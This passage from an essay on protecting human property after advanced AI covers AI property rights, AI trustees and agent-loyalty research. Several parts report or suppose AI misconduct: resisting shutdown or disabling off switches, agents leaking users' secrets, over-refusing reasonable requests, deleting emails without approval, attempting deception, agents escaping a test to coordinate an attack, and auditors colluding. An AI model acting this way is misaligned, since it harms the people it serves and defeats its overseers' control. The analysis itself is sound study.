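Filan doubted this because the A systems still do useful work, so the AIs could agree to rob only those who do none. Assadi answered that newer systems will eventually make the A systems useless too. The A systems would still own their savings and would be "in exactly the same position as the humans", so they shouldn't want a rule that allows others to rob the useless.

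Filan pointed out that this assumes AI keeps improving after humans become obsolete. He thought that plausible, but could imagine AIs eventually reaching the physical limits of what a given amount of matter can do. Assadi replied that an AI can lose its job without a better one replacing it. For example, a system that is ideal for making one kind of bracelet may be useless when children start to want another kind.

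AIs might also stay useful by accepting upgrades. Assadi asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan expects upgrading humans to be harder, because engineers can inspect an AI's workings and design it for later improvement, while brains didn't evolve to be inspected or improved that way. Assadi said human upgrades needn't be as cheap as AI upgrades, as long as they aren't hopelessly inefficient.

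Suppose an AI owns $100 million and would gain $1 million from a division of human property. If it cares only about money, it should refuse whenever taking part would raise its chance of later losing the $100 million by more than one percentage point. Assadi thinks the precedent would raise that chance a good deal, but under Filan's line between the useful and the useless, the increase would be small for an AI that expects to stay useful. The precedent also wouldn't threaten an AI that expects its developer to delete it when a better version arrives, because it doesn't expect to own anything after it becomes obsolete.

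Filan also said that people already face a similar choice when they kill pigs for food, because more capable beings might one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that pigs don't spare other creatures. He also argued that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know from the start that they will have successors, but added that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. Filan remarked that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, even though they have certainly considered how AIs might judge them.

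Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate to rob humans, because weaker AIs might fear for themselves and refuse to work. Filan imagined a case in which the strongest AIs do 60% of all work and weaker ones do 40%. The strongest could then destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap systems would still be best for simple jobs. If he is right, a coalition of weaker AIs, striking out of fear for themselves, could protect humans who depend on them and have no labour of their own to withhold.

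Assadi doesn't want to rely heavily on the comparison to human retirees, because people have special norms about the elderly. But he thinks property can exist without any particular human instinct. Hunter-gatherers often made a successful hunter share his meat, and might mock, shun or kill him if he refused. So he sees secure property as a way to coordinate large economies, which AIs might need as much as people do.

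Humans who commanded AIs would still grow old, unless medicine ended ageing. But a president who commanded AIs could protect her own retirement savings without protecting anyone else's. A judge today can't easily do that, because her rulings will apply to her too.

Two more general arguments for leaving human property alone are in tension. Assadi claims in *The case for AI property rights* that robbing one owner frightens all the others, which is why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. Others argue that human holdings would be too small a part of an AI economy to be worth taking. But robbing a group of owners will frighten other owners less if the group is small and unlike them. The city of Prichard also stopped paying its 150 pensioners even though their pensions cost little.

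### What would human votes be worth?

A government that wants tax revenue needs workers who are healthy, educated and reasonably content. Workers can strike, emigrate or hide their income, and the state may need them as soldiers in wartime. So even rulers who don't care about their citizens have some reason to treat them well. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this reason by replacing human work. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the results.

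Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies a similar argument to AIs under human command. Throughout history, the rich and powerful have depended on workers and soldiers. If robots did both jobs, Carvalho argues, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He considers this extreme outcome possible but does not predict it. He compares ordinary people to the samurai, whose skill with swords mattered little once conscripted peasants had modern rifles.

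States funded by oil offer a partial test because they need little tax from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide citizens with health care and many public jobs.

The Saudi case doesn't entirely refute the theory. In 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion of extra spending. He didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he evidently wanted to prevent a revolt. A ruler whose AI police never refused an order would have less to fear from a revolt and so less reason to pay.

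Trammell and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, think the gloomy view may be too fatalistic (*Controlling the capital after AGI*, 2026). Nearly every developed country makes large payments to the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly, although employers don't value their labour highly. Trammell and Ho explain how this can last even if no taxpayer cares about the people who receive the money. When a rich man cheats on his taxes, a legal system funded by the other taxpayers forces him to pay. They keep funding it because any one of them who stopped would be punished too.

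This is a good reply to the claim that a state will support only productive people, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which no human is productive. Today's taxpayers have reason to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. Pensions did grow under dictatorships that didn't need votes, but those dictators still needed workers and soldiers, who would one day want pensions. No country has had to decide what to do with a population whose work it didn't need.

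If humans commanded the AIs, mutual punishment could continue as long as several rich owners had reason to fear each other or the state. It would stop working if one small group controlled the tax inspectors and the police, because nobody could punish that group. If the AIs were independent, they would have to punish each other for failing to support humans, and it isn't obvious why they would start.

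Trammell and Ho are cautious about such arrangements. They describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners cooperate only with others who make an annual payment to the rest of the population, so every owner would pay to keep the others' cooperation. But a shock could end the arrangement, or the owners could agree to drop the payments, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

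Ways of supporting people differ in how much control they give people over the assets that support them. Someone who lives on a basic income has only a vote. If the state puts assets in a national fund, it also has a say as a shareholder. If it gives people their own shares, they can vote those shares themselves and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. People would have the most control if each citizen owned machines that they could stop or destroy with a switch. The switch would let owners who don't work stop production, as workers can by going on strike.

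Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches would be very dangerous. Some passive owners, such as a six-year-old or a man with dementia, couldn't use a switch sensibly. Whoever repaired the machines might also be able to disconnect it.

### Who would the courts obey?

Ownership of a flat or a share is often just a row in a database that a state or company maintains. The row protects the owner only if someone can notice when others ignore it, has enough force to stop them, and is willing to use it.

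AI staff under human command could be much better at noticing theft. They could read every guardian's accounts in a county where clerks now check only that the figures add up. They could also make it cheap to sue over £500. Paid enforcement might work better than it ever has for an owner whose trustee, relative or company is stealing from her.

The person who commands the AIs may want the property for himself. To confiscate a pensioner's flat, a ruler now needs a registrar to change the records, police officers to remove her and judges who won't object. Any of them may refuse, or leak the order to a newspaper. With obedient AI staff, he would only have to give the order. Owners would need some of the AIs to answer to someone else, such as a judge the ruler can't dismiss. The orphans of London and the owners of Native American trust accounts also had to seek help outside the government that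 held their money.

Independent AIs would presumably want courts to settle their disputes with each other. Hanson hoped the same law would cover humans. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger TheZvi thinks AIs might take human property while respecting each other's, and notes that powerful groups have often done this to rich but politically weak people. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who likens human property claims against superintelligent AIs to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

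Assadi takes seriously the danger that another arrangement could replace today's property system. Property might belong only to a single dominant AI, only to AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating, or to all AIs but no humans.

Assadi accepts that a single AI strong enough to do everything itself would have nobody to frighten off by seizing property, and no reason to spare anyone. He thinks this unlikely because it would probably require AI to improve itself very quickly without new chips or much outside data. He puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5–10%. If many AIs develop gradually, they will spend years working inside human institutions and accumulating assets under human law, and may then find that law difficult to replace.

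Assadi disputes the idea that better coordinators will rob everyone else by comparing Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man couldn't understand how Amazon organises its business, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. But both live under a government stronger than Amazon. The example shows that an unsophisticated owner can be safe when an independent enforcer exists, and under AI dominance humans would have to worry about the enforcer.

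Conquests are a harder test, since the stronger side often answered to nobody. Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal families kept their lands under British rule, until around 1948. In Tasmania, the gap in technology was enormous and the two sides shared no law. British settlers killed many of the inhabitants there, and the government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Some Tasmanian women whom seal hunters had taken as wives have living descendants. Assadi concludes that humans will be safer if they and the AIs start out in the same legal system.

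The Cherokees are an awkward case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted American farming methods and a government modelled on the American one. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their land. President Andrew Jackson's government didn't protect them, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of those who remained to move west. Assadi thinks the policy was a mistake even in terms of American self-interest, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight. Even if he is right, the Cherokees suffered most of the harm.

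Filan drew a further lesson, which is that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He wondered what would happen if each AI had, say, a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property. If there were 200 AIs and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Assadi replied that AIs might police each other to protect the system, as the American government should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. The safety of human property would then depend more on whether AIs stopped the thieves among them than on whether the average AI was honest.

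Even Assadi expects some people to lose their property in wars and revolutions. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at roughly 5–10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### What would human savings buy?

A company that plans to sell more shares has a reason to treat its shareholders well. AI-run companies might have a similar reason to treat humans well if they want land, power stations and computer chips, nearly all of which humans would own at first. A bank balance would give humans less bargaining power because it is a claim on goods that AIs would produce, and AIs could cancel it without losing anything they couldn't make themselves.

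Even if humans commanded the AIs, most savers would have little to offer. The owners of the AI companies could finance new machines from their own profits. A government that taxed those profits heavily wouldn't need to borrow from pensioners, so it would lose one of its reasons to keep inflation low.

Humans might also keep all their assets and still lose their influence. People who expect this often point to Europe's aristocracy, which Barnett used to argue the opposite. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and dominated politics. They were well placed to own the factories and railways too, but much of the new wealth went to people who had started with one mill or mine and reinvested the profits.

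Diversifying through an index fund may not fully protect modern savers from this, because such funds mostly hold large, established companies. In a period of very rapid change, much of the growth may be in new companies that don't sell shares to the public. Shareholders also find it hard to supervise managers who understand the business better than they do, and supervising AI managers would be harder still.

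Suppose human assets grow by 5% a year and the whole economy by 20%. After 20 years, humans would be about 2.7 times as rich, but their share of the world's wealth would have fallen by 93%. They could live very well on that, as Barnett would say. But they would own far less of what AI companies needed, and so have much less to bargain with.

Defenders of the retirement comparison answer that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and some are extremely rich. The Duke of Westminster's family owns some of the most expensive streets in London because in 1677 an ancestor married a 12-year-old heiress whose land included fields that later became Mayfair.

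Sceptics reply that people tend to notice only the heirs who kept their money. Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles in the 18th century, about 2% of its population, and far fewer of their descendants can live on rents today. But many of those nobles were never rich, so this comparison may overstate the decline. The families that kept their wealth also had courts that kept recognising their property titles. Russian nobles, whose land the Bolsheviks took after 1917, mostly lost everything they couldn't carry abroad.

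### Property for AIs

Humans might have more to offer AIs if the law allowed AIs to trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose making humans safer by letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They don't think AIs would need the right to vote.

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to reprogram it or shut it down, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

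Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. These numbers are invented, but they have the right pattern. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

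A treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because the victim of a breach couldn't go to court afterwards. Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would help much either, because humans couldn't convince AIs that they would always respect it, and the right would benefit AIs only at humans' expense.

Ordinary contracts are different because both sides gain. Humans might supply computing power and get a new medicine in return. If many such trades raise the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each side, peace is worth more than a surprise attack, which is worth 4. A side that expects peace then has no reason to attack. A side that expects an attack is still better off fighting, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

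It also gives AIs something to lose, such as savings that a court can take in fines. Fining an AI is useless if it owns nothing and already expects its owner to shut it down.

The argument depends on what humans can sell. If trade adds only 0.5, peace is worth 3.5 and attacking is again the better option. Salib and Goldstein think human work may keep some value for longer than many people expect. Even if AIs become better at everything, they may prefer to spend their time on the most valuable tasks and pay humans to do the rest. This is comparative advantage, and it relies on AIs' time being scarce. If anyone can run another copy of an AI that does an hour of a gardener's work for one cent, nobody will pay the gardener more than about a cent an hour, so she could still find work but couldn't live on the wages.

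Assadi assumes that AIs would leave human property alone to avoid frightening other owners, even if humans just lived off it and AIs didn't want their labour. In the example, this would make an attack less profitable rather than make peace more profitable. If the damage to investment and trade among AIs reduced the attacker's gain by 1.5, an attack would bring 2.5, less than the 3 from peace, even if humans had nothing to sell.

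He also thinks property rights would change which AIs companies build, whereas Salib and Goldstein take AIs' goals as given. If an AI could keep its wages, the company that built it would recover its costs only if the AI chose to hand over some of those wages, so the company would have a commercial reason to make sure its AIs shared its aims.

Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to give away its wages could probably also train it to leave humans alone, in which case nobody would need the property rights. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to train this way and later ones may not, so the legal system should be ready before the training fails. Filan also asked why companies would spend so much on AIs they didn't own. Assadi suggested that the law could give companies a fixed share of an AI's income.

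Neither proposal would leave humans owning most property. TheZvi expects AIs with property rights to end up with all the capital, since they would be better investors. Assadi thinks AIs will control most property in any case. He wants them to hold it under the same law that protects humans' remaining property.

### The protections compared

| Protection | What it rests on | Enforcer today | If humans command the AIs | If AIs act for themselves |
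|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who hold a child's savings | Affection | Relatives | Still works inside the family | Still works inside the family, but not against AIs |
| Trusts for children | Paid enforcement, affection | Courts, and relatives who sue | Could improve, if the courts are independent of the commander | Lasts only if AI courts accept human claims |
| Guardianship of adults | Expecting one's own turn, paid enforcement, affection | Courts, relatives | Closer checks on guardians, but little defence against the government | AIs would need some other motive, since they don't expect dementia |
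| Rules for minority shareholders | Future cooperation, paid enforcement, votes | Judges, regulators, lawyers paid from what they recover | Weakens as controlling owners stop needing outside money | Lasts while AI-run companies want assets that humans own |
| Pensions paid from current taxes | Expecting one's own turn, votes, affection | Tax offices, legislators | Lasts while taxpayers can punish each other and rulers fear unrest | AIs would have to choose to pay |
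| Savings in bonds and bank deposits | Future cooperation, votes | Central banks, finance ministries | Weakens if taxes on AI replace borrowing | Lasts only if AIs go on accepting human money |
| Trusts set up by the dead | Paid enforcement, donors who want the same protection | Trustees, courts, attorneys general | Lasts while those in command want such trusts themselves | Lasts if AIs gain from running them or want similar trusts |

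## Could AI systems act as trustees for human owners?

Humans might be able to keep their property without the goodwill of every AI, as long as some capable AIs put human interests first. An AI trustee could manage a person's investments while other AIs checked its accounts and judged complaints against it.

A loyal AI could probably protect its ward's property better than human guardians have. An AI could have caught April Parks by comparing the bills she sent to different wards. It doesn't need to save for retirement, and it wouldn't inherit anything if its ward died. If it were cheap to run, it could look after £5,000 as carefully as £5 million. It could also listen in when a stranger phones an 82-year-old woman and tells her to move her savings.

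Software can also limit what an agent can do. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software engineering deals with several worries about AI agents in ways arguably stronger than the law's hold over a human agent. For example, a man with a power of attorney can empty his mother's account, leaving her to sue him afterwards, whereas a bank's computer can refuse any payment above a fixed limit, whoever asks for it. But tight limits would take away the wide powers a trustee needs to be of much use.

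### Can software be a trustee?

In 1992 Lawrence Solum considered what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, according to *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*. No AI can do so at present, because a trustee has to own the trust's assets and software can't legally own anything. Adrian McCullagh reaches this conclusion from British, Australian and American law in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026).

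A human trustee can still use AI. According to Brown's *AI and trusteeship*, English law lets trustees leave record-keeping and market analysis to software but requires them to make the discretionary decisions themselves. The Trustee Act 2000 lets them delegate some functions, but only to a legal person, and they can't escape liability by blaming a program.

Brown also thinks that trustees need human judgment. His example is a trust that held nearly all the shares in a company with a hotel in Torquay. A man who was entitled to 46/80ths of the shares asked the trustees to hand them over. That would have given him a controlling stake, which is worth more per share, so the other beneficiaries would have lost out. The court had the shares sold on the open market instead. Brown thinks current AI cannot make such decisions, but this is doubtful, since a lawyer can explain the problem in two sentences.

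AI systems lack legal personality, but legislators could grant it, as they have to companies. Brown describes a proposal by Anselmo Reyes for AI trustees assisted by human "protectors". Punishing an AI trustee would be harder. Courts deter human trustees by threatening their savings, licences and liberty. An AI has none of these, though it could have savings if the law let it own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose.

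Steve Murphy, an American trusts lawyer, suggests a way round the present law in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025). A company would serve as trustee, and its human manager would have to follow an AI's directions. The settlor would train the AI on her emails, journals and answers to hypothetical cases, so that it could decide as she would have. If Beryl Buck had trained such an AI, a court could have asked it whether to spend her money outside Marin County. Murphy warns that the tax authorities might treat a settlor with this much influence as still owning the money. Living beneficiaries also have reason to worry, because the AI would put the dead settlor's wishes ahead of their interests.

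### Who is liable when an AI agent loses money?

A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, according to Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave*. But companies can still try to shift the loss by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

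*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms warned users about relying on the output and limited the company's liability. Software firms that serve lawyers often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the lawyers might lose the legal protection for their clients' secrets. AI companies may therefore accept such duties to customers who can insist on them, but passive owners seldom can.

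Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would impose some of these duties by law. The June draft, published as the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers AI agents that act for people on large online platforms. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause harm that it could reasonably foresee. It must act with the care of a prudent person and keep records that the user can see. Most of these duties are standard in trust law. Users couldn't waive the duties, and the regulator would count each affected user separately when setting fines.

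Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to a Senate committee. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or someone tricks it.

In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) would put the duty of loyalty on the companies that build and run agents, since software has no money to pay damages. They don't expect private lawsuits to be enough. If a company's AI steers a woman's £200,000 into a fund that charges 0.2% a year more than a similar one, she loses £400 a year and probably never finds out. The company may even have secretly told the AI to do this. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that whoever deploys an agent can give it hidden instructions that conflict with the user's, which would breach a human agent's duty of loyalty.

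### An AI that obeys the law

Other researchers want AI agents to refuse illegal orders even when obeying would serve the user's interests. For example, such an agent wouldn't help a son rob his mother. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this approach, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal.

A law-following AI trustee would give a human owner less protection from the government. The London orphans' Act, the transfer of Polish pension savings and the use of foster children's benefits were all legal, or at least survived in court. A law-following AI would presumably have carried them out faster than human officials did.

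Existing laws may also have gaps when applied to AIs. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules against financial market manipulation that legislators wrote with humans in mind. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for an AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

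### When the trustee is much cleverer than the owner

Parents know enough to cheat a five-year-old in a trade, and they also shape what she wants and believes. If they are religious, she will probably believe in God. AIs far more capable than humans might change what adults want in the same way. One critic of economists' forecasts about AI suggests that adults might need legal protection for their minds, as children do, but isn't sure it would work.

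That would be a big change, because property law mostly lets adults make bad bargains. But it wouldn't have to cover everything. Many countries already restrict addictive things and leave adults free in most other matters.

The comparison matters for trusts because an adult beneficiary can normally approve a deal in which her trustee has a personal interest, and that approval does little to protect her if the trustee can talk her into almost anything. Warner's ban on waivers would help, since an agent couldn't persuade its user to waive the duty it owes her.

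### How persuasive is AI now?

Current AI can't shape adults the way parents shape a small child, but it is already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

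The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AIs moved views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, they narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

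The human debaters matched the AI when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Both accurate and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people, and the number of false claims had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group, and an AI raised it by 21.3p. This experiment is the closest to a trustee's situation because it involved real money, though very little.

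Five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither group was detectably more willing to donate. This is reassuring about a single conversation with a stranger, but an AI trustee might talk to its ward every day for 15 years, and nobody has tested the effect of that. An AI's persuasiveness could also help its ward. Most victims of cryptocurrency investment scams don't realise they are being scammed, and an AI might be better than a bank cashier at convincing them.

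### Do AI agents put their users first?

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents keep their users' secrets from the other side and resist being misled. GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. Made-up endorsements and false urgency changed its financial recommendations.

The researchers measured leaks with a score,

L = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

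where w is how damaging each secret is, from 1 to 3, and s is how much of it the other side can work out, from 0 to 1. Suppose an old man's agent is looking for a flat. It reveals the highest rent he can pay (w = 3, s = 1), hints that his lease is about to end (w = 2, s = 0.33), and hides how much he likes the garden (w = 1, s = 0). L is then 3.66/6, or 0.61.

Huang and colleagues then trained small models with a reward equal to task progress, scored from 0 to 1, minus half of L. This cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points. But an agent that completed the task and leaked everything would still have received 0.5, more than the zero given to an agent that leaked nothing and made no progress. Someone has to choose how heavily to penalize leaks, and the user may never be told what they chose.

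*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) found a similar tension in 13 leading models. In one example, a woman is asking $15,000 for her car and tells her agent not to reveal that she would take $12,000. A disloyal agent reveals it when a buyer asks for her lowest price. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests, such as summarising the user's own notes. Special instructions and further training reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other. An AI trustee would need to avoid both, because its job includes paying for things like school fees as well as protecting the money.

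*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested how far twelve models favoured sponsored products. A short extra request from the user removed this bias in every model, though harmful sponsored products remained a problem. An adult could learn to make that request, but a six-year-old or someone with dementia probably wouldn't.

Greenwood gave an older, smaller model a written contract that set out its duties, and it acted properly in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. The result is weak evidence about kickbacks, because the specific check for them applied in only two of the 40. Most of these experiments test whether an outsider can trick or pressure an agent, not whether an AI with aims of its own would take its ward's money if it expected to get away with it.

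A trustee who exceeds his powers breaches the trust even if he means well, and a few reports describe AI agents doing something similar. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. They also describe a security researcher at Meta who told her AI agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails without waiting, though one incident doesn't show how often agents ignore such instructions. The researcher noticed and complained, which a six-year-old whose trustee sold her shares probably couldn't do.

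Even a perfect test result would be weak evidence of how an AI trustee would perform over decades. If an agent passed all 1,041 test cases in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 350, at 95% confidence. If it made ten decisions a day for a girl from age six to 21, that rate would mean about 160 failures, assuming her affairs resembled the tests. Her trustee would also be a different model by then, unless companies stopped replacing their models every few months.

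### Who would check the AI trustee?

*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford 2026) argues that the law traditionally required trusts to have identifiable beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. A human beneficiary of an AI trustee would have that claim but might not be able to follow what the trustee was doing.

Other AIs could follow it for her. If three AI auditors each missed one theft in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one in a thousand. If they were copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they would still miss one in ten. So the owner would want to hire auditors from rival companies and pay them for the thefts they found. Warner's draft would let independent bodies certify agents, but not a body that gets most of its revenue from one provider or is owned by one.

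AI auditors might also cooperate with the trustee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This shows that large numbers of AIs can coordinate without permission, at least when they come from the same company. It isn't direct evidence about auditors, because nobody had hired those agents to watch each other.

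Human auditors with AI assistants could confirm some things fairly easily, such as whether the fund's shares exist and who received each payment. Judging whether the trustee had chosen the best investments would be much harder. According to Mondaq, the legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks monitoring becomes impractical when agents make decisions at machine speed and nobody can interpret them. A clever trustee might also talk an auditor out of her doubts. Making the AI answer in short messages at human speed might be a simple precaution. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, this worked against current models in arguments about public policy.

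Judges could order the company behind an AI trustee to repay the money or hand the fund to another company. This could work better than suing a penniless guardian, since a large AI company has substantial assets to lose. Brown notes that trustees generally don't have to give beneficiaries their reasons, so English judges would probably need to demand more explanation than they do now. Under AI dominance, though, AIs would also decide whether anyone carried out the judge's order.

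### Could owners control the machines themselves?

If no trustee is safe enough, owners could keep more control themselves. Trammell and Ho compare several ways of supporting people after AI takes their jobs, from regular cash payments to equipment that its owner can switch off.

Cash is the simplest option, and it lets people buy whatever they want, including shares. But people who are used to wages may save too little or invest badly. A government could bar them from borrowing against future payments, as the US does with Social Security, but it could also end the payments.

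A national fund would own shares for everyone. It might invest in private companies that don't accept small savers, and by voting all its shares together it might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have as separate shareholders. The danger is that whoever runs the government also controls the fund. Argentina's government took over private pension savings within a month, and it would be easier for a government to take a fund it already controlled.

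Personal shareholdings are harder for a government to take quietly. But people could sell them for too little, perhaps on the advice of a very persuasive AI. Trammell and Ho mention restrictions on selling, which would protect careless owners but also constrain those with a good reason to sell. Millions of small shareholders would also find it hard to act together, and a controlling owner could dilute their stakes. One remedy would be to let minority shareholders veto certain changes to the company.

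Off switches would give owners the most direct control. The state might have to install them, because it could do so faster and more cheaply than millions of small owners could. Trammell and Ho also think spreading control widely might protect people other than the owner, as the American Founders argued about guns. Without widespread control, the richest few could use their machines to gain political power in a world where drones build more drones.

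An owner who can switch off a millionth of the country's data centres would lose her income by doing so, and hardly anyone else would notice. Her threat matters only if many other owners would join her, and each would be tempted to leave the shutdown to the others. If they all did join, they might cut off hospitals and water pumps that they depend on themselves. A blackmailer who stole control of enough switches could make the same threat, and an AI that feared a shutdown would have a reason to disable the switches first.
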